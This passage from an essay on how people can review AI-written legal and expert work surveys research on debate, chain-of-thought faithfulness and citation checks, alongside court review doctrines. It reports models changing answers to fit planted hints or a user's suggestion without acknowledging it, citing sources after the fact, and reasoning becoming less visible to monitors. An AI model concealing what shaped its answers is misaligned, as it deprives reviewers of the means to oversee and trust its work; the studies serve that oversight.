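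These judges knew less only because they had not read the story, and most could have answered the questions if they had. A reviewer of expert work may have every document and still lack the skill to follow the argument. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations with AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat one-sided advice throughout. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results in that comparison were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the judge saw the same material but was weaker.

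Debate should therefore help a lawyer who has not read the inspection report more reliably than one who has read it but cannot tell whether an ordinary owner would have worried about the cracks. The engineer's letter from the previous section's example would also not come up in a debate if neither debater had found it.

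## Whether the written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

Reviewers and debaters can test only the argument on the page, but an AI system may have reached its answer in some other way. Suppose the homeowner's lawyer had ended the question with "I assume she is in time". The system might have adopted that answer because the lawyer suggested it, then written five lines that lead to it. The memo could look the same if the system had worked the answer out from the dates.

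An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises. It is faithful to the degree that the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. An argument can be valid even if its reasons didn't produce the answer, and a faithful argument can contain a mistake if the reasoning that produced the answer did.

### When validity is enough

A reviewer judging a single memo may not need to know whether its written reasoning reflects how the system reached the answer. If the premises are true, nothing relevant is missing and every step follows, the claim is in time, whatever led the system to say so. Lean accepts proofs on this basis, and a court applying *Chenery* judges an agency's order by the reasons the agency gave.

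Faithfulness matters more for predicting the next memo. If the lawyer's suggestion decided the answer, the system will probably also agree with the next lawyer, even if that lawyer's client is too late. Someone who had approved ten sound memos would then know little about whether the eleventh was sound.

Whether the written reasoning shows how the answer was reached also matters when nobody can check all the work behind a summary. Suppose an AI system reviews 60 studies of iron supplements and reports that it discarded 40 for high risk of bias. A reader could open a few of the 40 and confirm the risk. But if the system looked for flaws mainly in studies that contradicted the reader's stated view, the selection would be unfair even if every reason it gave were true. To discover this, the reader would have to apply the same standard to the 20 studies the system kept.

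Researchers often assume that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 medical papers.

### Planting a hint

Nobody can read a model's reasons directly, so researchers usually supply a reason themselves and look for it in the text. Young (2026) describes the procedure in *Lie to Me*:

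1. The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and records the answer.
2. The researcher asks again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher concludes that the hint influenced it.
4. For these cases only, another model judges whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

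The result is a simple share:

Faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

If hints change 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of them, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had that rate in the best-known of these experiments, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). The experiment added six kinds of hint to questions from two standard tests, one of general academic knowledge and one of graduate-level science. According to Young, DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39%, and reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

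Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size hardly predicted them.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgment. A different scoring method, which searched for keywords before consulting AI judges, raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6% for the same answers.

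How often models acknowledged an influential hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of those presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9% of those citing a professor's opinion, and 35.5% of those presenting the answer as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. This is worrying for expert work, where an AI system will meet a senior colleague's opinion or its own earlier draft far more often than a stolen answer key.

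Models can also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, a 2025 paper, reports that when models were asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, they sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. It found unfaithful answers in 16.3% of question pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3% for DeepSeek-R1.

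### Incomplete reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that the hint test treats an incomplete account as unfaithful. No short text could report all of the many calculations a model performs in parallel. The reasoning may leave out the hint and still describe steps the model used.

To test this, they measured whether reasoning that omits a hint can transmit its influence. They gave a model the original question, without the hint, together with the reasoning it had written after seeing the hint. The indirect effect of the hint is

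P(hinted answer | original question, reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer | original question, original reasoning)

where P is the probability the model gives to the hinted answer. If this probability is 10% with the original reasoning and 35% with the other, the indirect effect is 25 percentage points. For hints that cited a professor, the effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The written steps therefore helped to produce the answer, although they didn't mention what had shaped them.

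Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. If n answers followed the hint and c of those acknowledged it, the chance of at least one acknowledgment in k attempts is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With the professor hint and 16 attempts, this chance came close to 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints in the question's metadata or formatting, extra attempts made little difference.

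The rise supports their view less than it appears to, because any model that occasionally mentions a hint is more likely to do so at least once in 16 attempts than in one. If 8 of 128 answers acknowledge the hint, the chance of seeing an acknowledgment is 6% when drawing one answer and 67% when drawing 16 of them. A lawyer usually reads only one memo, so the single-attempt rate is more relevant. The experiments also used only small models, none of which was specially trained to reason at length.

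An incomplete account can be as unhelpful to the lawyer as a false one. If the suggestion that the homeowner was in time led the system to overlook the cracks, the system may still have calculated the deadline from the dates in the memo, but the lawyer would not learn why it left out the cracks.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, therefore repeated Anthropic's experiment with harder clues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). One clue was an email saying that the answer was 4 more than the solution to a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta. METR also replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve, so that a correct guess was very unlikely.

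METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning. A model plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue in only three of them. METR's standard is looser than Anthropic's. If a clue reads "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it saw the numbers in a dream, METR counts the reasoning as faithful as long as it shows the multiplication and the addition. When METR required the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, it was not reliably faithful even for complex clues.

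METR then had another model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and decide whether the first model had used one. It detected 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. Detection stayed at about 99% for the simplest clues, probably because a model that can't solve a problem struggles to write a convincing solution. A reasoning check may likewise catch a hidden influence by finding an unsupported step.

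The false alarms would matter more in practice. If 10 of 1,000 memos depended on a hidden influence, a detector with these error rates would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 38 others. METR's instructions also made the models use the clues reliably, and METR acknowledged that this could have made them mention clues more often than usual.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar difference between easy and hard questions in two large models. They trained a small program, called a probe, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity as it wrote. They also stopped the model partway and made it answer immediately, and had another model read the unfinished reasoning and identify the answer it had reached, if any.

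On general knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the answer long before the text revealed it. The models kept writing as if the answer were still undecided, and stopping them early saved up to 80% of the text at similar accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, early stopping saved only 30%, and the text followed the internal changes more closely. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch between the probe and the text by comparing how their accuracy rose as the model wrote, with 0 meaning that they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the mismatch was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so harder questions did not guarantee faithful reasoning.

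These results suggest that written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to complete the task. A limitation memo may not be hard enough to require it. A strong model could compare two dates without writing anything, and it doesn't need to mention that the lawyer hoped for a particular answer.

Explanations can still help people predict a model's answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an experiment in which a second model predicted how the first would answer a related question, such as one about a heart patient with slightly different details. Seeing the first model's explanation of its original answer improved the predictions for every model tested. The explanations therefore contained information about the next answer, though they may have left out important reasons.

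### What the reviewer receives

Most experiments on faithfulness study the model's full chain of thought, but a reviewer may see only the final answer. Young searched both the chains of thought and the final answers for words related to the hints. On average, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models suppress mention of the hint. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out much of the reasoning. In either case, someone who reads only the answer misses the hint's influence.

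*Beyond Training* (2026) found in vendors' documentation that OpenAI gave users summaries of its models' reasoning, not the full text. Anthropic offered full or summarized reasoning, but some of its models showed none by default. Even if the full reasoning includes a reason, a summary may omit it.

Full reasoning may also become less useful. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists training against unwanted reasoning among the pressures that researchers fear will make it less informative. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning (reported by 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

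### Citations added after the answer

Citations can be unfaithful too. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced what the model wrote. A model may write that Berlin is the capital of Germany because it learned this in training, then cite any retrieved page that supports it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

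To test for it, they had Command R+, a model built to cite sources, answer questions using passages from Wikipedia. They copied a few words, usually two to four, from a statement in an answer into a passage that the model had not cited for that statement, then asked the question again. When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

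The experiment covered one model and had no comparison in which the researchers planted nothing. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added one in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, using a much smaller model. They measured

P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still available.

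When researchers planted words in relevant but uncited passages, the model moved its citation for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Comparing results with and without planted words mattered most for passages that the model already cited for something else. If any citation of the passage counted, the rate was 100% without planted words and 79% to 90% with them, so the high rate with planted words is not in itself evidence that they attracted citations.

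Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages might cite the cartoon summary because it now contains the claim's wording. They did not check by hand how often this explained the result. The test therefore shows that a few matching words can redirect a citation, but it is less certain that the original answer came from memory.

Training agents by rewarding correct answers didn't help. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that developers had trained this way from the same small model. None moved its citations significantly less often than the original model, and one moved them significantly more often on one set of questions. The test could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, and it did not let the agents search for themselves. But the result fits *MedAgent-R1*, where an agent rewarded only for correct answers learned to answer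 from memory.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside a small Llama model for what makes it cite a document. They ran it on the same question, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of its internal activity from one run to the other to see which parts changed its decision to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. When they strengthened the parts involved by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had missed, and its answers hardly changed. At least in this model, on short factual questions, citing was partly separate from answering.

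A source check can't detect an unfaithful citation, meaning one to a source the system didn't rely on, because the source may still support the sentence. That does little harm if the reader only wants to confirm the sentence. But a system that remembers an old limitation period may keep using it after the statute changes and cite an outdated page that agrees.

Wallat and colleagues suggest changing the cited document to see whether the answer changes. The homeowner's lawyer could alter the date on a copy of the inspection report and ask for the memo again. If the deadline stayed the same and the memo still cited the report for it, the citation would not show where the deadline came from.

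### What each side can concede

Supporters of reasoning checks can accept that written reasoning often doesn't show how the system reached its answer, because a reviewer can check whether an argument is valid regardless of who or what wrote it. But they can't assume that a sound argument in one case shows how the system will handle the next. Source checks have a similar limit, since a correct citation shows where a reader can confirm a claim but not where the system got it. Checking the result doesn't reveal the system's reasons either.

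A reviewer can't check a reason that the system left out, and can test for one only after suspecting it. For example, the homeowner's lawyer could ask the question again and add "I assume she is too late" at the end. If the answer changed to match, the suggestion probably influenced it, even if the new memo didn't mention it.

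## Whether the courts' division carries over to AI work

Appellate courts defer to trial judges on facts and decide the law for themselves, largely because trial judges are better placed to find facts and appellate courts are better placed to settle the law. An AI system and its reviewer are in different positions from a trial judge and an appellate court, so a firm that copied the courts' division could spend its review time on the wrong questions.

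### Who has seen the evidence

Unlike a trial judge, the AI system that wrote the limitation memo heard no witnesses. It read the inspection report, which the homeowner's lawyer can read too. The lawyer can also phone the homeowner, ask how wide the cracks were in 2021 and look at her photographs. The lawyer reviewing the memo is therefore better placed to judge the facts than the AI system that wrote it, the reverse of the situation in *Anderson*.

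*Anderson* also required deference to findings based on documents, partly because repeating the work takes so much effort. That reason applies to AI work when the record is large. Suppose a system searches 20,000 emails about a building project and lists 40 that mention the wall. A lawyer can read all 40 in an afternoon, but she would have to read the other 19,960 to be sure the system missed none.

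She could read a random sample instead. If she reads 300 of the unlisted emails and none mentions the wall, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the unlisted emails do, which could still be 200 emails. A sample would show whether the system often misses relevant emails, but it would probably miss a lone letter from an engineer.

A trial also tests the evidence before any appeal, because each side's lawyers challenge the other's case. Nobody argued the builder's side before the memo reached the homeowner's lawyer, so the memo's statements of fact don't deserve the deference that a trial judge's findings get.

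### Whether the reviewer knows the law better

Fresh review of legal questions, as in *Salve Regina*, relies on appellate judges having more time than trial judges and colleagues to consult. The reviewer of an AI memo is often one busy lawyer, and an experiment on federal judges suggests that lawyer may be no better at law than the AI.

In the original experiment, Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann gave 61 American federal judges an invented lawsuit over a car accident. A passenger had suffered pain, disfigurement and similar harm valued at $750,000. Nebraska law allowed her the full amount, while Kansas law capped it at $250,000. The judges had to decide which state's law applied. The accident always happened in one of these states while both people lived in the other.

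The correct choice depended on where the court sat. Wyoming has a firm rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to be the state where both people lived. They also varied whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic, which should have made no difference.

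In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the same materials to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. They ran each of the eight versions of the case 25 times. GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic person. But the judges chose Nebraska law, which has no cap, in 69% of their decisions, although it was the expected answer in only 54%. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to limit a badly injured woman's compensation.

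The comparison has several limits:

- South Dakota's standard may allow more than one answer, as Posner and Saran acknowledge. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all in Kansas, which may be a legitimate use of the standard. Weighting each version equally, the published regression implies that judges gave the expected answer about 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and 45% under South Dakota's standard. The gap under the firm rule is therefore much smaller than the headline figures suggest.
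- The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to help them.
- The 200 runs are repeated answers from one model, so they do not show how 200 different AI judges would decide.
- GPT-5 and the judges received all the relevant law with the case, so the experiment did not test legal research. The materials described Kansas law as it stood before 2019, when the state's supreme court struck down the cap. A memo that relied on them today would be wrong however well it reasoned.

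The result also varied between models. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, but GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout gave the expected answer only 50% of the time. GPT-4.1 was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run, apparently because it always chose the state where both people lived.

In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran had already compared an older model, GPT-4o, with 31 federal judges on an appeal in a war crimes case. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, as law students had in the same experiment. The judges gave precedent less weight and were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-4o was the better judge, because many legal scholars think judges are sometimes right to depart from a strict reading of the rules.

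For the limitation memo, these experiments are most relevant to what "the defect" means, especially if the lawyer supplies the statute and the leading cases. Whether the owner *ought to have known* of the defect is closer to South Dakota's standard, where reasonable judges can differ and a correct answer is harder to define.

A reviewer who is worse at law than the AI system can still help by comparing her reading with the system's and looking again when they differ. Suppose the system reads a statute correctly 95% of the time and the lawyer reviewing it 85% of the time. If her reading always prevails, accuracy falls to 85%. If there are only two possible readings and the errors are independent, she and the system agree 81.5% of the time, and the agreed reading is right in more than 99% of those cases. When they disagree, the system is right about 77% of the time, so the lawyer should look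 for her own mistake as well as the system's. Real errors overlap, because people and AI systems find the same provisions confusing, so agreement is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

### The same mistake in many memos

The courts' other reason for deciding legal questions afresh is uniformity, and it carries over well to AI. A human lawyer who misreads a statute affects her own clients, but a widely used AI system could repeat one misreading in thousands of memos. GPT-4.1, for example, got the Wyoming rule wrong every time.

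The same regularity reduces the time needed to review legal questions. If a firm's lawyers spend two hours settling what "the defect" means, they can use the answer in every later memo on the same statute. Over 50 memos, that works out to 2.4 minutes each. They can't reuse an answer about one owner's cracks this way.

### How courts review agencies that know more than they do

Judges often review decisions by people with far more technical knowledge, such as the scientists at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), makers of lead additives challenged the agency's order to reduce the lead in gasoline. The evidence that lead from car exhaust harmed people's health was suggestive but incomplete. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the order by five votes to four, but two judges in the majority disagreed about how courts should review such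 decisions.

Chief Judge Bazelon thought review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" was "dangerously unreliable". He wanted courts to make sure an agency's procedures exposed its evidence and assumptions to criticism from scientists and the public. Judge Leventhal replied that judges must learn enough science to tell whether the agency has acted rationally. He thought no review at all would be better than "a charade" in which judges approved decisions they didn't understand.

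The Supreme Court limited Bazelon's approach two years later in *Vermont Yankee*, holding that courts generally can't make agencies follow more procedures than the law requires. A law firm faces no such limit with its own AI system. It could require every limitation memo to state the earliest date the time limit might have started and, if the memo uses a later one, to explain why. The homeowner's memo would then have had to address the cracks. But the system could give a bad explanation, and, as Leventhal argued, somebody would have to understand the subject well enough to notice.

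Two Supreme Court decisions from June 1983 show what judges can and can't do without technical expertise. *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* concerned a federal rule that new cars must have either airbags or automatic seat belts. The road safety agency repealed the rule because carmakers planned to equip almost all cars with belts that drivers could easily detach. The justices unanimously held that the agency should have considered requiring airbags. This took no engineering knowledge, because airbags were one of the two options in the agency's own rule. The justices split five to four on whether the agency had adequately explained its doubts about the belts, a question that required more judgment about how drivers would behave.

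A reviewer can look for the same kind of omission in an AI memo by listing the facts and options it mentions and checking that the conclusion deals with each one. This check would expose the limitation memo's gap about the cracks, but it would miss anything the memo never mentions.

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, nuclear regulators had told licensing boards to assume that permanently stored waste would have no effect on the environment. The Supreme Court upheld this assumption, holding that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". The regulators had also considered the uncertainty and disclosed it.

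An AI system should not get the same deference just because it knows more than its reviewer. Congress gave the regulators the power to make that prediction, and they answer for it publicly, but nobody has given the AI system the power to decide whether the homeowner should sue or settle. Even agencies now get less deference than they did in 1983, because the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended deference to their interpretations of the law (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*).

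### Following the chain of reasons

In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), Canada's Supreme Court set out how to review an official's reasoning. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false Canadian identities. The Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate, relying on an exception for children of a foreign government's representatives or employees.

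Canadian courts usually ask whether such a decision was reasonable, even on a question of law. They do not first work out their own answer and then compare it with the official's. They read the official's reasons and look for two kinds of serious flaw:

- The reasoning fails on its own terms, for example because it is circular or the conclusion does not follow from the analysis.
- The decision can't be justified given the facts and the law, for example because it ignores important evidence or the wording of the statute.

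The court warned judges against a "line-by-line treasure hunt for error", since a small mistake doesn't make a decision unreasonable. It also said officials must give fuller reasons when a decision could have severe consequences for someone. Vavilov won because the Registrar had not addressed strong evidence in the rest of the provision and in earlier cases that the exception covered only people with diplomatic privileges. As under *Chenery*, judges generally can't uphold a decision for reasons the official did not give.

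A less expert reviewer can often do this reasoning check. The homeowner's lawyer can see that the memo skips the question of whether the cracks would have worried an ordinary owner, without having to decide it herself. She would send the memo back for an explanation.

The approach is less reliable for AI work in one respect. An official who writes a careful explanation has usually had to think about the problem, so the explanation is some evidence of care. But an AI system can write a coherent explanation for almost any conclusion in seconds. If the lawyer sends the memo back, she may get a smooth paragraph on why the cracks did not matter, and she will then have to judge whether it is true.

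### Expert witnesses

American judges also have to decide whether a jury may hear an expert witness whose field they don't know. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes the party that calls the expert show that the testimony would help the jury and that it is more likely than not to meet three further conditions:

1. The opinion rests on sufficient facts or data.
2. The expert used reliable principles and methods.
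3. The expert applied them reliably to the facts of the case.

The limitation memo has sound data and a sound method, counting three years from the date the statute sets. It fails on the application because of its gap about the cracks. A source check covers only part of the first condition.

The Supreme Court's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) shows how a judge can reject an expert's conclusion without being an expert. Robert Joiner, an electrician and smoker with lung cancer, blamed his illness partly on chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses. Joiner was an adult whose exposure had been much smaller, and he had a different kind of cancer. The experts also cited four studies of people. The researchers in one were unwilling to blame PCBs for the deaths they found, and another did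 not mention PCBs.

The justices upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony. They held that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion", and need not accept a connection just because the expert asserts it. The judge could decide this by comparing the studies with the claims, without working out what caused Joiner's cancer.

But the gap can be hard to judge. Justice Stevens, who disagreed with part of the decision, pointed out that scientists may reasonably draw a conclusion from many studies even if none of them would support it alone. A reviewer who tests an AI report one citation at a time could wrongly reject such a conclusion.

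Judges also exclude experts over bad sources. Brewster's *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence* describes the 2025 case *Kohls v. Ellison*. An expert on AI and misinformation had submitted a declaration with citations that an AI tool had invented. The judge excluded the declaration and refused to let him file a corrected one, because the false citations had destroyed his credibility. She did not have to decide whether his opinions were right. Lawyers had traditionally relied on experts' opinions without much checking, but she suggested that they may now have to ask their experts whether they used AI and how they verified its output.

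### The proposed rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 applies when an expert witness relies on AI. It does not clearly apply when a party offers the AI's output without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the system without knowing how it works. A committee that advises the federal courts proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same conditions to the output itself.

The rule is not in force. The committee published a draft for comment in August 2025, then decided in May 2026 not to move it forward. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that critics found the original term "machine-generated" too broad and disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admissible without an expert. The committee redrafted the rule to cover only AI, but it would have to publish the new version for comment before adopting it. According to Bloomberg Law's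 *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the earliest the rule could then take effect was more than three years away.

*Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a letter from the advocacy group LCJ, reports that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the courts' work on AI rules.

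The redraft is still useful as a guide to reviewing a system that nobody can explain. According to Furman's report, a judge should usually find that an AI process's reliability has not been established if nobody can explain how it reached its result. But the party offering the evidence may overcome this by having an expert explain how developers trained the system and show, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. The judge should also consider whether those studies tested the system in circumstances like the case at hand, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it.

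### Fresh review of everything

In *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, Louisiana appellate judge Scott Schlegel suggests that if a trial judge uses generative AI to reach a decision, appellate courts might review every part of it de novo, including the findings of fact and rulings on evidence to which they normally defer. He argues that a human judge can explain how she weighed the evidence, but an appellate court can't examine an AI system's thinking or look for bias in its training data.

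His argument is strongest on the facts, because an AI system that assessed the evidence from documents did not have the trial judge's advantage of hearing the witnesses. His argument is weaker on explanation, because human judges don't always reveal their real reasons either. Posner and Saran found that judges often avoided the damages cap, yet most of their written opinions did not mention its effect on the injured passenger.

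Schlegel recognises that his proposal would give appellate courts more work and could slow down cases. It could also make results worse, because a court that always replaces a more accurate answer with its own will add errors, as with the lawyer who reads statutes correctly 85% of the time. "AI-assisted" can also describe very different decisions. A judge might ask a system to recommend an amount of damages, or she might decide everything herself and use it only to tidy her prose. An appellate court would have to know which she had done, and she would have a reason not to say because she could lose deference.

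### Reviewing the tests instead of the decision

Caputo proposes almost the opposite for government agencies, which reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory. He argues for "deference to audit", in which courts defer to an agency's use of AI if the agency has properly audited the system for quality, fairness and accuracy. Specialist auditors would test whether the system behaves as the agency claims, and judges would check that the agency had followed proper audit procedures.

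The approach resembles Bazelon's, because judges would not assess the technical merits themselves. Caputo's example is a model of how pollution spreads through the air. A court can't tell whether the model's parameters are appropriate, but it can ask how the agency validated the model and whether it monitored the results.

The agency would keep a dossier on each AI system it relies on. Among other things, the dossier would record:

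- what the system does, and how often the people reviewing its output use their power to overrule it
- how accurate it is, including for different groups of people and kinds of case
- how it fails when testers try to make it fail
- what changes the agency has made to it, and who is responsible for it

If an update substantially changed the system's decisions or its reasons for them, the agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. This would apply to a benefits system that switched from relying on work history to relying on medical evidence, even if it approved as many claims as before.

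Caputo prefers testing partly because, he writes, an AI system's reasons exist, "if anywhere", in patterns of internal activity that people can't yet interpret. The dossier would therefore list the explanations a system can produce and their known limitations, without requiring the system to be fully explainable. He hopes better methods will one day let courts verify an AI's reasoning directly, but treats this as more speculative.

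Audits also save work. Caputo complains that existing procedures have made government slow, and cites a revision of the limit on fine particles in the air. The revision took three years to change one number, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments. One audit of an AI system can support many decisions, so the auditing work doesn't grow with each one.

Its weakness is that an error rate doesn't show which decisions are wrong. Suppose a firm tests its AI system on 200 limitation questions with known answers, and the system gets 20 wrong, an error rate of 10%. In 20 of the questions, the owner had noticed some damage before getting a report, and the system got 10 of these wrong, compared with 10 of the other 180. The homeowner's lawyer should then worry about a 50% risk of error rather than 10%. Caputo's separate accuracy figures for different kinds of case would reveal this if the testers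 had thought to separate out these questions. The lawyer would still have to read the memo to find out whether the answer was wrong this time.

Schlegel and Caputo both start from the difficulty of explaining AI decisions. Schlegel would have people redo each decision, while Caputo would have them test the system. A law firm can use testing to decide which parts of its memos a person needs to review.

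### Dividing the hours on the limitation memo

Suppose the homeowner's lawyer has rough estimates of how often the system gets each of the memo's four questions wrong, and of how likely she is to catch a mistake. If every uncaught mistake costs 100, a check is worth

loss removed = chance of error × chance of catching it × 100

The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Question | Chance of error | Chance of catching it | Loss removed | Time | Loss removed per hour |
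|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does "the defect" mean? | 0.05 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 2 hours | 2.0 |
| When did she see the cracks? | 0.02 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 15 minutes | 7.6 |
| Ought she to have known of the defect then? | 0.20 | 0.40 | 8.0 | 3 hours | 2.7 |
| Should she settle? | 0.30 | 0.20 | 6.0 | 4 hours | 1.5 |

The date check removes the most loss per hour but the least in total. The check on what she ought to have known removes the most in total, even though the lawyer would miss more than half of the errors. Together, the four checks take nine and a quarter hours and reduce the expected loss from 57 to about 37. More than half of the remaining loss comes from the settlement advice, where mistakes are common and hard to recognise.

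An appellate court would defer to the trial court on the date and decide the meaning of the statute afresh. On these figures, the lawyer should check the date first, because opening a report takes minutes while retrying a disputed fact takes days. She should check the statute's meaning only after the question about the cracks.

In *Minimal Oversight*, a theory of how to divide limited review among AI tasks, Azevedo (2026) notes that choosing by such a ratio makes sense when costs rise in proportion to effort. This method can fail when a check is useful only if the lawyer finishes it. If she has exactly three hours and checks the date first, she no longer has time for the question about the cracks. She can then check the statute, which would bring the total removed to 5.9, but spending all three hours on the cracks would remove 8. With 15 more minutes, she could check both the cracks and the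 date and remove 9.9.

### What would change the order

Some of these rankings depend on small differences in the estimates. If the lawyer could catch 27% of bad settlement advice instead of 20%, the settlement check would remove the most loss in total. At 36%, it would also remove more loss per hour than the check on the cracks. A lawyer who has settled many building disputes might well reach that level. If she caught only 30% of errors about the cracks, that check would remove no more loss in total than the settlement check, and no more per hour than the statute check. Experiments on reviewers give little basis for choosing between 30% and 40%.

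The date check ranks first because it takes little time. If the lawyer had to interview the owner and search for old photographs, and this took more than about 43 minutes, the check on the cracks would remove more loss per hour. Most date errors might also be harmless, since the owner could be wrong by months without changing the answer. If only one in four mattered, the date check would remove a loss of about 0.5, or 1.9 per hour, which is slightly less per hour than the statute check.

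Reusing an answer has a larger effect. If the lawyer's reading of the statute will also correct 49 similar memos, her two hours of work reduce the expected loss by 200 instead of 4, and checking the statute becomes the best use of her time. A firm that handles many claims under one statute should therefore follow the courts and decide legal questions afresh, though a lawyer with a single claim has less reason to.

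The calculation also treats the four questions as separate, although the settlement advice depends partly on whether the claim is late. Suppose half of the bad settlement advice comes from mistakes about the cracks, and catching such a mistake also corrects the advice. The check on the cracks then prevents a further loss of 0.15 × 0.4 × 100, or 6, for a total of 14. If the lawyer does that check first, the settlement check prevents less loss than the table shows.

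A firm should also measure the system's error rates in memos that nobody has corrected yet. Azevedo warns of "masking", in which a reviewer's corrections make a system look more reliable than it is. If the system gets the question about the cracks wrong in 20% of memos and reviewers fix 40% of those errors, only 12% of the finished memos are wrong. A firm that used the 12% figure would value the check at 4.8 (1.6 per hour) instead of 8 and rank it below the statute check.
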